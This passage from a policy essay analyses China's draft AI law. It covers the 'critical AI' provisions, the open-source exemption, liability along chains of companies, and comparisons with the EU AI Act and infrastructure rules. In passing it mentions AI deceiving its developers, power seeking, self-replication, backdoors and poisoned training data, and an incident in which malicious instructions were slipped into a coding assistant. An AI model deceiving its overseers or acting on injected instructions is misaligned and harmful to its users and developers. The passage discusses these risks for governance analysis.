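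The drafters are closer to the supporters of separate rules than the length of their text suggests. Cheng wanted the law to be "coarse rather than fine" and to leave detailed rules on autonomous vehicles and medical AI to sector laws. Zheng Zhifeng, another drafter, argued that it should leave questions without a consensus, such as property rights in data, to later legislation.

### Official legislation from 2023 to 2026

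The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing to submit to the Standing Committee. Wang Hongyu, a senior official in the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, explained lawmakers' approach in a July 2024 speech reported by Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Wang repeated the slogan that Zhang had quoted, that failure to develop is the greatest insecurity, but used it to argue for a gradual approach. Wang said lawmakers should first interpret existing laws flexibly, then authorise rules for particular uses and pass "small, fast, and nimble" laws on urgent problems. A general AI law, in Wang's view, should concentrate on basic issues common to the whole field. The newsletter's author predicted that a general law would take at least two or three years.

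By 2026 the official wording had changed. The State Council's plan for that year, as quoted by Legal Daily, calls for faster progress on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. It also calls for laws on shared elements such as data, computing power and algorithms, and on "key application scenarios". The Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2026 is more cautious. It lists AI among the preparatory projects, not among the 15 bills for continued review or the 19 for a first review. The responsible bodies should research and draft the preparatory projects, and the Standing Committee may review them if circumstances allow.

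Officials have since promised faster legislation without choosing between a general law and separate rules. At a briefing in May 2026, Vice-Minister of Justice Wu Zeng praised small, fast legislation and also promised quicker work on a comprehensive AI law, according to the Chinese-language website of Global Times. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China to accelerate work on comprehensive AI legislation") reports that on 3 November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up both a basic, comprehensive AI law and legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and key application scenarios.

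Caixin noted that China still had no unified national AI law. Xinhua's *Roundup* of 6 November 2026 reported that the Standing Committee session that ended three days later adopted several laws, none of them on AI, but ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. Chinese bills normally go through three readings, so a national AI law is very unlikely before 2027. Scholars have continued to propose their own drafts, including a new one from Zhejiang University that Caixin reported in October.

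The term "critical AI" does not appear in the Standing Committee's 2026 plan, in the AI passage of the State Council's plan or in the November statement. The closest official phrase is "key application scenarios" (重点应用场景). It could cover some of the same systems, such as AI in hospitals or power grids, but it refers to uses of AI, so it does not obviously cover a foundation model that becomes critical because of its size and reach.

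## Where AI fits the infrastructure model and where it does not

Almost no published work seems to address whether rules written for infrastructure suit AI. Wang and colleagues welcomed the scholars' draft as flexible and friendly to innovation, and Concordia AI reviewed it in its newsletter AI Safety in China (2024), but both compared it mainly with the CASS model law. The arguments for and against the analogy therefore have to come largely from the legal texts, and partly from work on other subjects.

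The infrastructure model fits best when AI is applied to critical information infrastructure (CII), the first type of critical AI in Article 50, because a regulator has already decided that the surrounding system matters and a known operator runs it. Most of the difficulties in applying the model concern foundation models.

### Can companies tell whether they are covered?

Concordia AI called the criteria for critical AI vague, and published accounts of them differ. In Concordia AI's summary, a foundation model qualifies by compute, parameters "or" usage, while the CSET translation has "and". Wang and colleagues describe critical AI as applications with a significant effect on infrastructure, individual rights or societal interests, which leaves out foundation models. A company's lawyers could easily disagree about the criteria in the same way.

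Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法* ("AI legislation"), argued that the risk levels in the EU's AI Act centre on critical infrastructure and basic rights, and that the criteria are so elastic that a new interpretation could move a product from one level to another. The first two types of critical AI in Article 50 of the scholars' draft concern the same two areas. Xu and Zhang also warned that a product can keep its risk label after the risk has fallen. Self-driving cars, for example, may deserve strict regulation now but much lighter regulation once the technology and the roads have improved.

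The CII rules set a discouraging precedent because companies spent almost five years after the Cybersecurity Law passed in 2016 without knowing who would count as a CII operator (DigiChina, *After 5 Years, China's Cybersecurity Rules for Critical Infrastructure Come Into Focus*, 2021). Operator status affected which equipment they could buy and how they could send data abroad. The government implicitly treated Didi as an operator when it announced a review of the company under rules that then applied only to CII.

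The drafters could reply that designation works and that the delay came from missing implementing rules. In DigiChina's account, the 2021 regulations came much closer to settling which operators were covered because they explained how officials would designate them. An AI law could come with such rules from the start. But the draft would need revision first, because only Article 53, on registration, mentions an official notice, while the other duties simply bind "developers and providers of critical AI." A strict regulator might argue that a company with an obviously enormous model should have begun its yearly assessments before any notice arrived.

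The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A developer can estimate this before training begins, commonly by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, and two trillion more tokens would put it over. The developer of a model over the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users, and can change the threshold.

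A fixed compute threshold may become outdated, however, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same compute. If a developer used them to train a leading model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the model would have been below the 10²⁶ reporting threshold in the American executive order of 2023, but it would still exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

A fixed compute threshold will probably cover fewer capable models over time. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model at the EU threshold with a sixth of the compute after one year and a thirty-sixth after two.

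This partly supports the draft. The phrase "a certain level" cannot go out of date, and a test of capability, which Zhang Linghan seemed to have in mind, would track the danger more directly than compute does. But such a test needs agreed benchmarks, and a developer cannot be sure of the result before training the model. A reasonable compromise would leave the number out of the statute and put it in the grading guidelines that regulators must keep up to date under Article 61. Publishing a figure along with the law would remove much of the objection to unclear grading, which Zhou Hui also raised. If regulators took five years, AI companies would spend that time without clear criteria, as CII operators still did in 2020.

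### Attacks on AI and harm from AI

The CII rules protect systems the country needs. In 2016, Liu listed the dangers as damage to infrastructure, denial-of-service attacks, and the interception, theft or destruction of data. Liu also proposed separating "system security" from "content security". Under that division, hackers who take a chatbot offline threaten system security, while a chatbot that gives dangerous advice during normal operation is closer to a content problem.

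AI can do serious harm without being attacked or breaking down. Days before the scholars published their draft, AI Safety in China reported, Chinese and Western experts met in Beijing and agreed on five red lines for AI: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. The experts wanted governments to register training runs above certain thresholds. This would cover a model earlier than the draft does, because the draft's registration comes after designation. A duty to install security measures and appoint a security team would do little by itself to stop a model from deceiving its developer.

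The draft by Zhang and colleagues deals with such behaviour in Article 77, outside the critical AI section. The article would require developers of general-purpose AI to make it safe and trustworthy through "value alignment", meaning techniques that bring a system's behaviour into line with human values. Developers would also have to assess the AI's safety regularly, according to its risks and capabilities, and report the results.

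Article 77, on general-purpose AI, comes at the end of the chapter on special uses, after medical AI, autonomous driving and social credit. In the forum by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, Zheng Zhifeng counted general-purpose AI among the chapter's nine "application scenarios". The placement is odd because the draft defines general-purpose AI as having broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in multiple fields. That definition would cover most of today's chatbots, so Article 77 would apply to many models that never become critical. A very large foundation model would probably fall under the rules for both critical and general-purpose AI. Its developer would have to carry out a yearly assessment under Article 54 and a "regular" one under Article 77, and nothing in the text connects the two.

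Starting with security is still reasonable. An attacker who poisons a model's training data can make a safe system dangerous, so protecting the AI also protects the public. Yang Jianjun argued in the forum that the law should cover both the security of AI itself and the risks that arise from it.

The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", and CSET's translator chose between them case by case. The "security risk assessment" in Article 54 could equally be translated as "safety risk assessment". The wider reading seems right because the general assessment in Article 42 includes bias and effects on the public. The national standards mentioned in Article 62 could settle this in practice. If they included tests of whether a model can deceive its overseers or help someone build a weapon, regulators would be checking for much of what Article 77 is meant to prevent. Chinese research funding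 leaned towards security in 2024. The National Natural Science Foundation's call for projects on AI safety and security emphasised poisoned data, hidden backdoors and inputs designed to mislead a model, according to AI Safety in China.

Americans have connected AI with critical infrastructure in two ways. Going into 2024, Congress was interested in the safety of AI used inside infrastructure. The Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks* described this as perhaps the main shared concern in a boundless debate. This concern matches the first type in Article 50. In August 2026, *The Invisible Backbone*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called on the President to designate the AI industry itself as a critical infrastructure sector.

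ARI applied a test that the US cybersecurity agency had proposed for new sectors. The criteria are whether the companies form a coherent sector, whether disruption would be debilitating, whether existing rules leave a gap, and whether coordination would help. The sector would include model developers, data centres, chipmakers and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. The threats include theft of trained models and physical attacks, such as Iran's March 2026 strikes on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Designation would give the sector a lead agency, shared threat information and common security standards.

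ARI sees AI companies mainly as targets that need the state's help, while the scholars' draft treats companies with critical AI mainly as sources of risk that need supervision. But ARI also wants developers to build reliable systems, and it cites a review of 74 studies in which human oversight weakened once an automated system had offered an answer.

The draft's chapter on promoting the industry has its own version of ARI's idea. Article 15 calls for secure hardware and regular inspections in computing infrastructure. If a company can no longer run such a facility, Article 16 would let regulators appoint another to take it over. The infrastructure analogy fits data centres well because other companies depend on them and need someone to keep them running.

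### One operator or a chain of companies

A power company runs its own control room, so the CII Regulations can place the duties on that company. A foundation model may pass through several organisations. Suppose a laboratory trains a model, a cloud company sells access to it, a software firm uses that access to build an assistant for reading medical scans, and a hospital buys the assistant. If the assistant misses a tumour, the cause could lie with any of the four.

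Article 90 would generally hold the companies that build on a foundation model, or use the result, responsible when their activities break the law and infringe other people's rights. The foundation model's provider would share liability for the full damage only if it knew or should have known about illegal activity and failed to act. The model's developer would also have to sign a contract with those who build on the model, setting out permitted uses, legal liability and how risks will be handled.

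Cheng Ying argued in the forum that an AI law should divide liability between foundation model developers and those who build on their models. She said current legislation tends to put responsibility on the service provider, which often has little control over the technology.

The shared liability rule in Article 90 suits misuse better than hidden defects. If a customer runs a scam with the model and the provider ignores complaints, victims have a claim against both. If the laboratory's training left a flaw that nobody has noticed, there may be no illegal activity for the provider to know about. But if the model is critical AI, Article 85 would presume the provider at fault for the damage. The draft does not explain how the two articles fit together. The contract requirement and the shared liability also apply to different companies. In the example, the laboratory would have to sign the contract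 as developer, while the cloud company would share liability as provider.

Finding the right regulator could be just as hard. The laboratory's model might be used in hospitals, banks and schools. Articles 54, 56 and 57 would have the laboratory report to the "main oversight department for AI", but Article 59 uses that term collectively for every department with some responsibility for AI. The laboratory might have to send its yearly assessment to one or all of them.

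Cheng cited a British white paper that found general-purpose models too broad to fit easily within any single regulator's remit. Xu and Zhang named five Chinese bodies that already share regulatory work, including the internet regulator and the police ministry. They warned that agencies might compete for powers and pass difficult cases to one another, and they proposed a national AI authority that would coordinate the work and leave detailed rules to each sector. Article 58 of the scholars' draft provides for a coordination mechanism that would write rules on grading and on the security of critical AI. The draft also provides for a single national registration platform, but neither measure would determine which body investigates an incident.

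The difference between CII and AI is one of degree, because CII is less tidy than this comparison may suggest. DigiChina suggested that the complicated division of powers over CII resulted from a bureaucratic struggle. Chen Yuefeng (2018), in *关键信息基础设施保护的合作治理* ("Cooperative governance of critical information infrastructure protection"), argued that a government split into levels and departments has obvious limits in protecting CII, and that the state needs a close partnership with companies.

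ARI points out that only a handful of companies build the foundation models that other sectors use, so a weakness in one model can spread to many products. In July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into Amazon's coding assistant Q Developer. The compromised extension had 964,000 installations, and the instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error. Incidents like this strengthen the case for treating widely used AI as critical, but they also weaken the case for supervising it sector by sector. The draft law could resolve much of this difficulty by naming one lead regulator for foundation models, as the EU did with its AI Office, and leaving the energy regulator in charge of AI inside the grid.

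### A free model in a power grid

Article 95 excludes "free and open-source AI" from the whole law. Suppose a developer publishes the weights (trained parameters) of a very large model for free, and a power company uses it to forecast demand and suggest how to balance the grid. The grid's control system is CII, so this is AI applied to CII under Article 50, and the model may also be large enough to count as a critical foundation model.

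Read literally, Article 95 exempts the model from the law, so nobody has to register it or assess it each year as critical AI. Han Xuzhi's explanation in the forum by Yang, Zhang and colleagues points to a narrower reading. Han argued that law can regulate only human conduct, not technology itself, and described the exemption as covering the act of providing open-source AI for free. On that reading, the publisher would be exempt, but a firm that sold a forecasting product based on the model would not.

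Two other articles support Han's reading. Article 41 requires developers and providers to check open-source frameworks for vulnerabilities, so the drafters evidently expected the law to cover products with open-source parts. Article 90 has its own exception for open-source foundation models. Although this exception does not require the model to be free, it would be mostly redundant if Article 95 had already removed open-source foundation models from the law.

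Even on Han's reading, the result depends on who adapts the model. If a software firm sells the power company a finished product, that firm is a provider and has the critical AI duties. If the power company downloads the model and adapts it for its own use, it may be only a user. Han wanted to regulate development meant to supply AI products, and a tool used only inside the company might not qualify. The only duty in the critical AI section that clearly binds users is Article 51's preference for secure equipment and services.

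The grid would still have some protection, because the CII Regulations do not exempt open-source software. The power company would have to test its systems every year and report major incidents. But those tests cover cybersecurity weaknesses and might not reveal that the model gives bad advice during an unusual heatwave. The purchasing rules also fit free software badly. It is unclear whether a free download counts as a purchase, and the company's fine for skipping a required security review is a multiple of the purchase price, which would be zero for a free model.

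The gap exists because the drafters moved most of the infrastructure model's duties from the operator to developers and providers, and then exempted some of those developers and providers.

How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. *基于业务场景的大模型安全风险评估体系研究* ("A security risk assessment system for large models based on business scenarios"), by Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), proposed assessing models partly by their role in a business process. The group includes staff of an electric power AI institute and a grid company's finance arm. A model that drafts maintenance reports is much less worrying than one whose suggestions engineers follow in the control room, yet Article 50 would seem to make both critical if they run inside CII. Sun warned against treating AI as uniform and would presumably oppose this.

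Han defended the exemption mainly as a way to protect the open-source ecosystem. Openness also lets outsiders examine a model. According to AI Safety in China, Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, made this point in March 2024 but also wanted all future models to pass safety or security certification. One argument against the exemption is that the publisher usually knows most about how it trained the model and cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

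The draft also leaves "free" and "open source" undefined. Some Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, publish a model's weights and also sell access to the model. On Han's reading, the draft would exempt the published weights but not the paid service. On the literal reading, it is unclear what would be exempt. It is also unclear whether a model counts as open source if its developer publishes the weights but keeps the training data secret.

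The EU's AI Act exempts providers of free, open-source general-purpose models from some duties, unless the models pose systemic risk. A similar exception for critical AI would close part of the gap in Article 95, but it would put duties on the publisher. The drafters could instead treat any company that adapts a model for use in CII as its provider. The power company would then have to register and assess the model it uses, and the publisher would keep the exemption Han wanted.
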